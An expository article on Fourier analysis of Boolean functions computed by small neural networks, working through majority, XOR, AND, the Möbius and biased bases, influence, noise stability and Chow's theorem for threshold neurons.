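# Fourier analysis of Boolean functions computed by small neural networks

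## What is the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function?

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions is a branch of mathematics and theoretical computer science that studies functions of bits by rewriting them as weighted sums of parities. A Boolean function takes n bits and returns one bit. A parity indicates whether the number of true bits in a chosen group is odd or even. The weights, one for each group of inputs, are the function's Fourier coefficients, and the full list is its spectrum. The method is much older than its use on neural networks. In a textbook on the subject, O'Donnell (2021) traces the expansion to Walsh in 1923, and its first use on Boolean functions apparently to Muller, who computed coefficients in 1954 while classifying the functions of four bits.

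A neural network whose inputs are bits computes a function of this kind. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The ReLU activation function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs and pass their results to the next layer.

Take three input bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either +1 or −1, and a layer of two ReLU neurons:

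A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

Let the output be A − B − 1. With three bits there are eight possible inputs, so the truth table has eight rows.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
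| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The output column gives the network's output for every combination of inputs, but it doesn't directly show how the output depends on them, such as whether x₁ matters on its own, only together with x₂, or only jointly with both other inputs. In this table, the output is the value that most of the inputs have, which is easy to see in eight rows but would be hard to see in a thousand. The Fourier expansion shows how the output depends on the inputs for any table.

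### Parities as products

Throughout, +1 stands for false and −1 for true. The main benefit of this encoding is that it simplifies XOR, the operation that returns true when exactly one of two bits is true. In *Fourier Analysis of Boolean Functions*, Schweighofer (2017) compares the common encodings: with false as 0 and true as 1, the XOR of x and y is x + y − 2xy, while with +1 and −1 it is xy.

The same is true of larger groups. A product of +1s and −1s is −1 exactly when it contains an odd number of −1s, so multiplying the inputs in a set S gives the parity of that set, usually written χ_S(x). The parity of the empty set is the constant 1. Since n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, there are 2ⁿ parities, as many as there are rows in the table.

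### The expansion theorem

O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, states the central theorem for any function f from n bits to the real numbers. There is exactly one way to write it as a weighted sum of parities:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), with the sum running over all sets S of inputs.

The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S.

We can construct such a sum from the function's truth table. For each row a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the product (1 + a₁x₁)/2 · (1 + a₂x₂)/2 · … · (1 + aₙxₙ)/2 equals 1 when x = a and 0 on every other row, where at least one factor is zero. Multiplying each row's product by f(a) and adding the results therefore gives a sum that equals f on every row. Each input appears in only one factor of each product, so expanding the products gives no squares, only constants times parities.

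The Fourier expansion is unique because the parity functions are orthonormal under the inner product that averages f(x)g(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. In the product of two parities χ_S and χ_T, any variable that belongs to both sets appears squared and drops out, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. This leaves the parity of the variables that belong to only one of the sets. If S and T differ, at least one variable remains, so the product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and its average is 0. If S and T are the same set, the product is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1.

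The parities are therefore orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are perpendicular. Functions on n bits form a space with 2ⁿ dimensions, one for each input, so the 2ⁿ parities form a basis for it. The Fourier coefficients of f are its coordinates in this basis, so they are unique.

Orthonormality also supplies a formula. Multiply both sides of the expansion by χ_S and average over all inputs. Every term except the one for S vanishes, which leaves

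f̂(S) = the average over all x of f(x) χ_S(x).

When f is Boolean, the product f(x)χ_S(x) is +1 on rows where the function and the parity agree and −1 where they differ. Its average, the coefficient, is therefore the fraction of rows where they agree minus the fraction where they differ. A coefficient of 1 means that the function is that parity, −1 means that it is the parity's negation, and 0 means that the two agree on exactly half the rows.

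The same argument works for pseudo-Boolean functions, which take bits and return any real number, because it doesn't depend on f returning only +1 or −1. Examples include a neuron's activation and a logit, the score from which a network derives its final answer.

The sine and cosine features that researchers have found in networks trained on modular addition differ from parities because they belong to the group of integers modulo N, while parities belong to the group of n-bit strings under XOR. Hatami's lecture notes, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, which share their title with O'Donnell's book, treat the two cases separately.

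### Three-bit majority, worked in full

Maj₃ denotes the output column of the network above. Its coefficient for each parity is the fraction of rows on which Maj₃ and that parity agree, minus the fraction on which they differ. The table shows this calculation for one parity of each size.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Maj₃ | Constant 1 | x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | agrees | agrees | agrees | agrees |
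| +1, +1, −1 | +1 | agrees | agrees | agrees | differs |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1 | agrees | agrees | differs | differs |
| +1, −1, −1 | −1 | differs | differs | agrees | differs |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | agrees | differs | differs | differs |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | differs | agrees | agrees | differs |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | differs | agrees | differs | differs |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | differs | agrees | differs | agrees |
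| Coefficient | | 0 | ½ | 0 | −½ |

Majority treats its inputs alike, so x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient as x₁, and the other two pairs have the same coefficient as x₁x₂. The expansion is

Maj₃(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Each input agrees with the majority on six rows of eight. The three-way parity disagrees with it on six rows of eight.

The expansion of the three-input majority function needs a cubic term because half the sum of the inputs is ±3/2 when all three agree and ±1/2 when one differs, while the majority is always ±1. The cubic term reduces the magnitude by 1/2 in the first case and increases it by 1/2 in the second. The pair terms are absent because reversing all three inputs reverses the majority but leaves the product of any two inputs unchanged. Each row of the truth table where the majority equals that product therefore has an opposite row where they differ, so the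 product's coefficient is zero.

The network adds its three inputs and clips the total. The coefficient on x₁x₂x₃ doesn't mean that any part of the network multiplies them together, because the coefficient depends only on the truth table. Any other network with the same table has the same spectrum.

The hidden neurons have spectra of their own. Applying the formula to column A gives

A = 5/4 + ¾(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + ¼(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − ¼x₁x₂x₃.

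Neuron B is non-zero on a single row, and all eight of its coefficients are ¼. Coefficients are averages, so adding or subtracting functions adds or subtracts their coefficients. In A − B − 1, the constants cancel, and so do the pair terms, because their coefficients are the same in both neurons. The remaining terms are the expansion of majority.

The terms that appear also depend on the encoding. With false as 0 and true as 1, majority becomes x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃, which has three pair terms and no single-input terms. Both formulas are correct, but the 0/1 products are not perpendicular to each other, so their coefficients do not measure agreement in the way described above. A claim that a network "uses pairs" has little meaning unless the encoding is specified.

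### Parseval's identity, weight and degree

Multiply the expansion of f by itself and average over all inputs. The product of two different parities averages to zero, and each parity multiplied by itself averages to one, so only the squared coefficients survive:

average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)².

By Parseval's identity, the sum of a function's squared Fourier coefficients equals the average of its squared values over all inputs. A Boolean function returns only +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its squared coefficients sum to 1. For majority, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1. For neuron A, the sum and the average are both 3.5, which is a check on the arithmetic.

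The squared coefficient f̂(S)² is the spectral weight on S. The weights of any Boolean function sum to 1. The weight on the empty set is the square of the function's mean, and the remaining weight is its variance. Majority returns each value equally often, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.

Analysts often group the weight by degree. A term's degree is the number of inputs in its parity, and a function's degree is the largest degree of any term with a non-zero coefficient. The weight at degree k, W_k, is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S of k inputs. Three-input majority has degree 3, with W₁ = ¾, W₃ = ¼ and W₀ = W₂ = 0.

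Degree is an unreliable measure for real-valued quantities inside a network, such as activations and logits, because a coefficient of one millionth counts as much as a coefficient of one half. The weight at each degree is a safer measure for these quantities. Boolean functions avoid this problem because, as O'Donnell notes, every coefficient of a Boolean function of degree k ≥ 1 is an integer multiple of 2^(1−k), so a non-zero coefficient cannot be arbitrarily small.

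Schweighofer describes the coefficients on small sets as the rough global behaviour of a function and those on large sets as its fine tuning, and hopes that the fine tuning matters little for many functions that occur in practice. This holds for the majority of three bits, whose expansion still has the correct sign on all eight inputs without its cubic term. It fails for the XOR of three bits, whose only term has degree 3, so removing that term leaves zero.

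### Influence

The influence of input i on a Boolean function is the probability that flipping that input, and nothing else, changes the output, when the input string is chosen uniformly at random. Its formula in the coefficients is

Inf_i(f) = Σ f̂(S)², with the sum running over the sets S that contain i.

To see why, take the value of f with input i set to +1, subtract its value with input i set to −1, and halve the difference. For a Boolean function, the result is ±1 where flipping input i changes the output and 0 where it does not, so the average of its square is the influence. In the expansion, this operation deletes every term without xᵢ and removes xᵢ from the terms that contain it. By Parseval's identity, the influence is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain xᵢ. For majority and input 1, the result is ½ − ½x₂x₃, which is 1 when the other two inputs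 disagree and input 1 decides the outcome, and 0 when they agree.

So each input of majority has influence ½. The formula gives the same value for x₁, with ¼ from the term in x₁ and ¼ from the term in x₁x₂x₃. For pseudo-Boolean functions, the sum of weights defines influence, because the output can change by different amounts.

The total influence of a function is the sum of the influences of its inputs. A set of k inputs contributes its weight to this sum k times, once for each input in the set, so the total influence is Σ k·W_k. For three-input majority, this is ¾ + 3·¼ = 3/2. Counting rows of the truth table gives the same value. On the two rows where all inputs agree, no single flip changes the output. On each of the other six, flipping either of the two inputs in the majority changes it, which makes twelve such flips over eight rows, an average of 3/2.

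A Boolean function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) inputs, however many the network receives. Each input the function depends on has influence at least 2^(1−d), and the total influence is at most d. Schweighofer derives the bound by dividing the second quantity by the first. A Boolean function of degree 1 therefore depends on only one input.

### Noise stability

Noise stability measures how f responds to small random disturbances to all its inputs at once, rather than to one flip at a time, as influence does. To define it, we draw x uniformly at random and form y by keeping each bit of x with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a fresh random bit. Corresponding bits of x and y then have correlation ρ. The noise stability of f at ρ is the average of f(x)f(y), which for a Boolean function with mean 0 is the correlation between the two outputs.

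For a single parity the calculation is short. The bits are independent of one another, so the average of χ_S(x)χ_S(y) is a product of one factor ρ for each input in S. Different parities contribute nothing in combination. Hence

Stab_ρ(f) = Σ ρᵏ·W_k.

High-degree weight therefore shrinks fastest under noise. Majority has Stab_ρ = ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. At ρ = 0.8, where each bit flips with probability 10%, this is 0.728, so the output stays the same with probability (1 + 0.728)/2, or about 86%. The output of a function that copies one of its inputs stays the same 90% of the time, and the XOR of three bits about 76%.

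Influence and noise stability, as defined here, weight every row of the table equally, as if inputs were uniformly random. A network in use may receive some inputs often and others never. Its expansion is still exact on every row, but its influence and noise stability may be poor guides to its behavior on the inputs it actually receives.

### The fast transform, and what "small" means

Computing each coefficient separately means taking 2ⁿ averages, each over 2ⁿ rows. The fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, which O'Donnell credits to Lechner (1963), computes them all with n·2ⁿ additions and subtractions. For each input in turn, it pairs up the rows that differ only in that input and replaces the two values in each pair with their sum and difference. After n rounds, it divides every value by 2ⁿ.

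For majority, with the rows in the same order as before, the steps look like this.

| Start | After x₃ | After x₂ | After x₁ | Divided by 8 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | constant |
| +1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | ½ | x₃ |
| +1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | ½ | x₂ |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | x₂x₃ |
| +1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | ½ | x₁ |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₃ |
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | x₁x₂ |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −½ | x₁x₂x₃ |

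The fast transform saves few steps when there are only three inputs. With twenty inputs, the table has about a million rows, and the fast transform takes about 21 million steps, compared with about a trillion for the direct method.

The size of the table is still the obstacle, because each additional input doubles it. Thirty inputs give roughly a billion rows, which one well-equipped computer can handle, but a hundred inputs give about 10³⁰, which no computer can. For exact Fourier analysis, a "small" network is therefore one with few enough inputs to list every case. The number of neurons matters much less, since running the network once on each row gives the value of every neuron for that row. For networks with more inputs, an analyst has to search for the large coefficients without writing out the table.

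## What do the spectra of XOR, AND and other simple functions say?

A function of two bits has four rows in its truth table and four Fourier coefficients, few enough to work out by hand. Of the sixteen such functions, two are constants, four copy or negate one input, and two are XOR and its negation. The other eight, including OR, are AND and the variants made by negating one or more of its inputs and output.

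| Which inputs are true | Copy of x₁ | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| only x₂ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| only x₁ | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| both | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Counting agreements with each parity gives the coefficients.

| Function | Constant | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | Influence of x₁ | Influence of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
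| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
| OR | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

### XOR and a copied input

XOR and the copied input each have a single nonzero coefficient, because each is a parity. The input x₁ matches the XOR column on two rows and differs on two, so its coefficient in XOR's spectrum is 0, and knowing only x₁ doesn't help predict the output. But flipping x₁ changes the output on every row, so the influence of x₁ is 1.

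Heckel, Schober and Bossert (2011), in *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks*, studied this gap in Boolean models of the kind biologists use for gene regulation. To measure how far an input determines the output, they used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. An input that is simply copied to the output has 1 bit of mutual information with it, while each input of XOR has 0. They proved that, when the inputs are independent of each other, an input is statistically independent of the output exactly when its degree-1 coefficient is zero. Influence depends on every term that contains the input, including the pair term, which holds all of XOR's weight.

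Unlike influence, the coefficient on x₁ depends on the direction in which the output changes. Switching x₁ from false to true can turn the output true, turn it false, or leave it unchanged, depending on the other inputs. The coefficient is the fraction of settings of the other inputs where the switch turns the output true, minus the fraction where it turns the output false. Influence is the sum of the two fractions. In XOR, the switch turns the output true when x₂ is false and turns it false when x₂ is true, so the coefficient is ½ − ½ = 0 and the influence is ½ + ½ = 1.

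If an input only pushes the output one way, nothing cancels, so its degree-1 coefficient has the same size as its influence. A function is called unate if this is true of all its inputs. AND, OR and majority are unate, and Heckel and colleagues note that all linear threshold functions are too. If an input to a unate function has a degree-1 coefficient of zero, that input has no effect.

### AND and OR

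AND is false on three rows of four, so it agrees with the constant 1 on three rows and has a constant coefficient of ½. Each input also agrees with it on three rows. The parity x₁x₂ agrees with it only when both inputs are false, which gives a coefficient of −½. The expansion is

AND(x) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

Each of the four terms has a weight of ¼. The constant contributes nothing to the variance, so the variance is ¾, two thirds of it from the two linear terms. By this measure AND is more linear than pairwise, although people often describe it as the standard example of two inputs acting together. Deleting the pair term leaves ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂, which still has the correct sign on every row of the truth table.

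OR has the same weights, with the minus sign on the constant. All eight gates in this family have coefficients of ±½, with an odd number of minus signs. This rule can be used to check a published spectrum. For example, ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ has no minus signs and equals 2 when both inputs are false, so no Boolean function has that expansion.

### If x₁ then x₂ else x₃

O'Donnell includes among his exercises the selection function, which returns x₂ when x₁ is true and x₃ when x₁ is false. The factor (1 − x₁)/2 equals 1 when x₁ is true and 0 otherwise, and (1 + x₁)/2 does the reverse, so the function is

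Sel(x) = (1 − x₁)/2 · x₂ + (1 + x₁)/2 · x₃ = ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₃.

The input that selects between x₂ and x₃ has no linear term. It affects the output only when x₂ and x₃ differ, and then it raises the output as often as it lowers it. All three inputs have influence ½.

The formula above also has no x₁x₂x₃ term, although the function uses all three inputs. A function's degree can be smaller than the number of inputs it uses, because a function has degree at most k exactly when it is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k inputs. This one is the sum of a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₁ and x₃, so its degree is at most 2.

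### Interpreting a single coefficient

If a Boolean function has coefficient c on a set S, it matches the parity of S on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the rows. At c = 0.9, it matches on 95% of the rows. According to O'Donnell, if a function differs from one parity on a fraction δ of the rows, every other coefficient has size at most 2δ. Here δ is 0.05, so the other coefficients are at most 0.1 in size.

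At most one coefficient of a Boolean function can have absolute value above ½. If two did, the function would match each of two different parities, or their negations, on more than three quarters of the rows. Those two would then agree with each other on more than half the rows, but different parities, negated or not, agree on exactly half. So a coefficient above ½ identifies the one parity that best approximates the function. At exactly ½ there can be ties, as in two-input AND, where all four coefficients have this size. As with majority's three-way term, even a large coefficient is not evidence that a neuron computes that parity.

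Small coefficients can matter a lot together. If we fill in the truth table of a ten-input function by tossing a coin for each row, each of its 1,024 coefficients has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/32, and the largest is likely to be about 0.1 in magnitude. The squares still sum to 1, so discarding every coefficient smaller than 0.2 in magnitude would almost certainly discard the whole function.

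An input is irrelevant only if every set that contains it has a coefficient of zero. In XOR, the coefficient on {x₁} is zero, but x₁ still affects the output because it belongs to another set whose coefficient is nonzero.

Similarly, the effect of switching one input is independent of another's value only if every set containing both has a coefficient of zero. In three-bit majority, the coefficient on x₁x₂ is zero, but the effect of x₁ still depends on x₂ through the x₁x₂x₃ term, because x₁ decides the outcome only when x₂ and x₃ differ. The inputs x₂ and x₃ of the selection function meet the condition, because switching x₂ has an effect when x₁ is true and none when x₁ is false, whatever x₃ is.

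A negative coefficient on a single input means that the output tends to be the opposite of that input. A negative coefficient on a pair means that the output tends to be the opposite of the pair's XOR. AND has −½ on x₁x₂ because it disagrees with XOR on three rows of four, and OR has +½ because it agrees with XOR on three. The sign of the pair coefficient is not enough to identify an AND, since negating an input reverses the sign of every term that contains it. For example, "x₁ and not x₂" is also an AND, but its expansion is ½ + ½x₁ − ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂, with a positive pair term.

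### Sign conventions in published spectra

The signs also depend on which number stands for true. O'Donnell admits that using +1 for false is "not so natural" from a logical point of view, and some authors use +1 for true. Changing the convention for both inputs and output replaces f(x) with −f(−x), which flips the sign of every coefficient on a set of even size, including the constant. The other coefficients and all the weights stay the same. Majority has only odd terms, so its expansion is the same either way, but AND and OR swap expansions, and XOR becomes −x₁x₂.

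A source that mixes the two conventions can therefore print a correct expansion under the wrong name. In *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026) train networks of logic gates by adjusting each gate's Fourier coefficients, which takes four parameters for a two-input gate instead of the sixteen an earlier method used. In the order of the table above, their worked example gives the coefficients of XOR as (0, 0, 0, 1), which is correct if +1 is false, and those of AND as (−½, ½, ½, ½), which is correct if +1 is true. Elsewhere the paper uses +1 for false, and under that mapping (−½, ½, ½, ½) is OR. The appendix lists all sixteen gates and gives AND as (½, ½, ½, −½). Recomputing the list from the truth tables confirms every row, so the slip seems confined to the example.

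Heckel and colleagues' definitions have the same mismatch. They define AND as +1 only when both inputs are +1, so +1 means true. But they define XOR as +1 when the inputs are equal, which is correct only if +1 means false. Their results on influence and mutual information don't depend on these names.

Another common convention is to keep the inputs as ±1 but write the output as 0 or 1. This halves every coefficient except the constant and reverses the sign of each one it halves. A table in the blog post *Fourier Transforms of Boolean Functions • 1* uses this convention for all sixteen gates.

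| Convention | XOR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 throughout, +1 is false | x₁x₂ | ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂ |
| ±1 throughout, +1 is true | −x₁x₂ | −½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ |
| ±1 inputs with +1 as false, 0/1 output | ½ − ½x₁x₂ | ¼ − ¼x₁ − ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂ |
| 0/1 throughout, 1 is true | a + b − 2ab | ab |

### The Möbius expansion

The last row of the table differs from the others in more than sign and scale. When the inputs a and b are 0 or 1, XOR has two linear terms with coefficients of 1, although neither input is correlated with the output. These terms appear when we replace x₁ with 1 − 2a and x₂ with 1 − 2b and convert the output to 0 or 1, which gives ½ − ½(1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = a + b − 2ab.

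The coefficient on a in this expansion is the output with only a true, minus the output with everything false. It compares two rows of the truth table, while a Fourier coefficient averages over all of them. For a set S of any size, the coefficient is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) f(T), with the sum running over all subsets T of S,

where f(T) is the output when the inputs in T are true and all others are false. These are the Möbius coefficients. The products they multiply form the AND basis, because a product of 0/1 inputs is the AND of those inputs. For two inputs the formula works out as follows.

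| Function | Neither true | Only a | Only b | Both | m(a) | m(b) | m(ab) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In this basis, the interaction of a group of inputs is the part of their joint effect, with every other input false, that smaller subgroups do not account for. In OR, each input alone raises the output by 1, and both together still raise it by only 1, so the pair has an interaction of −1. Two-input AND has only an interaction term in this basis, whereas linear terms make up two thirds of its variance in the Fourier expansion.

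Expanding the substitution for any number of inputs relates the two sets of coefficients. For a non-empty set S,

m(S) = −½ · (−2)^|S| · Σ f̂(T), with the sum running over all sets T that contain S.

For a single input, the factor in front is 1, so the Möbius coefficient on a is f̂({1}) + f̂({1, 2}). This is 0 + 1 = 1 for XOR and ½ − ½ = 0 for AND. The apparent linear terms of XOR come entirely from its Fourier coefficient on the pair {1, 2}.

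Möbius coefficients depend heavily on the choice of the all-false row as the baseline. The selection function, which returns b when a is true and c when a is false, has the Möbius expansion c + ab − ac. Only c has a linear term, because a is false in the baseline and the function then returns c. In the Fourier expansion, b and c have equal linear coefficients. NOR, the negation of OR, has four Möbius terms, 1 − a − b + ab, but only one if 0 stands for true in the inputs. The same change only reverses signs in a Fourier expansion. The degree of a non-constant Boolean function is the same in both expansions.

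The AND basis suits functions that depend on a few small conjunctions. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) gives the example of an AND of d bits, which is one Möbius term but has 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients. The paper also describes a drawback, which is that 0/1 products are not orthogonal. For example, the average of a · ab over the four rows is ¼. Squared Möbius coefficients therefore do not divide up the variance. For XOR they sum to 6, while the mean square of its 0/1 output is ½.

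*Learning to Understand* (2024) explains functions using Möbius coefficients as importance scores for groups of inputs, and compares them with the Shapley and Banzhaf values, two scores from game theory. The Banzhaf value of an input is the average change in the 0/1 output when that input switches on, over all settings of the others. This equals the degree-1 Fourier coefficient in the ±1 convention, so it is zero for both inputs of XOR. The Shapley value averages the change over the orders in which the inputs could switch on. It is also zero for XOR, because whichever input switches on first adds 1 and the other subtracts 1. In several of the paper's examples, a short Möbius expansion was up to twice as faithful to the original function as these values with the same number of terms. This supports including interactions, but a Fourier expansion also includes them, so the result doesn't favor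 either basis.

### Inputs that are rarely true

The formula x₁x₂ gives XOR on every row, however often each row occurs, but its coefficients measure correlation only when all rows are equally likely. If each input is true 10% of the time, the average of x₁ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so x₁ is not orthogonal to the constant function and the parities are no longer orthonormal.

For independent inputs, the solution is to rescale each input before multiplying. Let μᵢ be the mean of xᵢ and σᵢ its standard deviation, and define

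φᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

The products of the φᵢ over all sets of inputs form the biased Fourier basis, which Heckel and colleagues credit to Bahadur. Each coefficient is the average of the function times one of these products, with each row weighted by its probability. Parseval's identity still holds in this basis, as *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) also states. The weights of a Boolean function therefore sum to 1, and those on non-empty sets sum to its variance. When each input is equally likely to be true or false, μᵢ is 0, σᵢ is 1, and the basis reduces to the ordinary parities.

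The figures in the following example are original calculations with this basis, not published results. With each input true 10% of the time, μ = 0.8 and σ = 2√(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so each x equals 0.8 + 0.6φ. Substituting into XOR gives

x₁x₂ = (0.8 + 0.6φ₁)(0.8 + 0.6φ₂) = 0.64 + 0.48φ₁ + 0.48φ₂ + 0.36φ₁φ₂.

The weights are 0.64² ≈ 0.41 for the constant, 2 × 0.48² ≈ 0.46 at degree 1 and 0.36² ≈ 0.13 at degree 2. About 78% of the variance of XOR is now linear, and this share grows as true inputs become rarer.

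| How often each input is true | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Linear share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 28% |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 98% |

XOR and OR differ only when both inputs are true. If each input is independently true 10% of the time, this happens 1% of the time, so XOR almost always equals OR. Dropping the pair term leaves the linear function −0.64 + 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, which equals 0.96 when both inputs are false, −0.64 when one is true and −2.24 when both are. Its sign is wrong only in the last case, which accounts for 81% of its squared error. An analyst who tested a network on such data could find that a linear model predicts its output well and miss that the network computes XOR.

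AND changes in the opposite direction. Its expansion becomes 0.98 + 0.06φ₁ + 0.06φ₂ − 0.18φ₁φ₂, and the linear share of its variance falls from 67% to 18%. With rare inputs, AND is mostly pairwise and XOR is mostly linear, which is the reverse of what happens with uniform inputs. Calling a function "mostly linear" or "mostly pairwise" therefore requires specifying the input distribution as well as the encoding.

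Flipping an input of XOR always changes the output, whatever the distribution. Heckel and colleagues define influence as the probability that a flip changes the output. In the biased basis, this is the sum of the weights on sets containing the input, divided by σᵢ², which for XOR is (0.48² + 0.36²)/0.36 = 1. *Concentration on the Boolean hypercube via pathwise stochastic analysis* (2019) leaves out the division. It defines biased influence as the flip probability multiplied by 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the input's two values. This gives 0.36 for the same input.

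The biased basis requires independent inputs. If two inputs tend to be true together, the products of the φᵢ are no longer orthogonal, so their squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance. If some combinations of inputs never occur, different sets of coefficients can fit all the data equally well.

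## Which functions can a single neuron compute?

The simplest artificial neuron has only two possible outputs. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and returns the sign of the total:

f(x) = sgn(L(x)), with L(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ.

A function of this form is called a linear threshold function. Three-bit majority is sgn(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and AND is sgn(1 + x₁ + x₂). If L is zero on some row, a small change to a₀ removes the tie without changing any output, so we can assume L is never zero.

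Bruck (1989), in *Harmonic analysis of neural networks*, proposed studying networks of these neurons through their Fourier coefficients, because their nonlinearity made them hard to analyze by other means. He used this method to examine how much more a neuron can compute if it takes the sign of a polynomial instead of a weighted sum, and whether a Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections between its neurons, can have exponentially many false memories. The survey chapter *Fourier Transforms and Threshold Circuit Complexity* (2013) also dates the arrival of spectral methods in this field to the late 1980s, and it mostly covers circuits of many threshold neurons.

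### Why one threshold neuron cannot compute XOR

If f is the sign of L, then f(x)L(x) equals |L(x)| for every input x. L is never zero, so the average of f(x)L(x) is positive.

The same average also follows from the two spectra. By Plancherel's identity, which extends Parseval's identity to two different functions, the average of their product is the sum of the products of their matching coefficients. The only coefficients of L are its constant and its weights, so

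a₀f̂(∅) + a₁f̂({1}) + … + aₙf̂({n}) = average of |L| > 0.

XOR's only term is x₁x₂, so the left side is zero for any weights. This contradicts the inequality, so no threshold neuron computes XOR.

The proof also excludes every parity of two or more inputs, and any other function with no weight at degrees 0 and 1. It excludes only two of the sixteen functions of two bits, XOR and its negation, and a threshold neuron can compute the other fourteen.

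A function can have some weight at those degrees without being a threshold function, though. The selection function, "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃", has half its weight at degree 1, but x₁ affects its output without having a linear term. That cannot happen in a threshold function, because threshold functions are unate.

### Chow's theorem

A threshold function's constant and single-input coefficients distinguish it from every other Boolean function, threshold or not, so they determine all its other coefficients. Chow proved this in 1961, and O'Donnell credits Tannenbaum with an independent proof in the same year. These n + 1 numbers are now called the Chow parameters.

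To prove this, let f be the sign of L, and let g be any Boolean function with the same Chow parameters. By Plancherel's identity, the averages of f·L and g·L depend only on these parameters and on L, so they are equal. On each row, f(x)L(x) equals |L(x)|, while g(x)L(x) equals |L(x)| if g agrees with f and −|L(x)| if it doesn't. A single disagreement would make the average of g·L smaller than that of f·L, so g equals f on every row.

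The Chow parameters of three-bit majority are 0, ½, ½ and ½. Majority is the only three-input function with these values, so they also determine the remaining coefficients, which are 0 for each pair and −½ for the three-way term.

The theorem also limits the number of threshold functions. With ten inputs, each coefficient is an average of 1,024 values of ±1, so it has 1,025 possible values. Eleven such coefficients have about 2¹¹⁰ combinations, so at most about 2¹¹⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ Boolean functions of ten bits are threshold functions.

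An analyst who knows that a neuron has a hard threshold can identify its function from n + 1 averages, called its Chow parameters, without computing the other 2ⁿ − n − 1 Fourier coefficients. This doesn't work for an output computed by several layers. For example, XOR and its negation have the same Chow parameters, all zero, but give opposite outputs on every input.

A neuron's Chow parameters are different from its weights. With no constant term, the weights (3, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1) both give three-bit majority, in which all three inputs have coefficient ½. With weights (5, 2, 2), the first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the neuron copies x₁ and the coefficients are 1, 0 and 0. An input with a nonzero weight can therefore have no effect on the output, which is easier to see from the coefficients than from the weights.

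Chow's proof gives no method for finding suitable weights from the parameters. More than forty years later, O'Donnell and Servedio's *The Chow Parameters Problem* gave an efficient randomized algorithm that does so approximately.

### How much of the weight is at degrees 0 and 1

At least half of a threshold function's spectral weight is on the constant and the single inputs. Gotsman and Linial proved this in *Spectral properties of threshold functions* (1994). The proof starts from the same equation as the XOR proof. Only the degree-0 and degree-1 part of f contributes to the average of f·L, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that average is at most √(W₀ + W₁) times the root mean square of L. The average of f·L also equals the average of |L|. Since L is a weighted sum of random signs, the average of |L| is at least 1/√2 times the root mean square of L, by Khintchine's inequality. Dividing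 and squaring gives W₀ + W₁ ≥ ½. The bound also holds when L has a constant term, because we can treat the constant as the weight of one more input.

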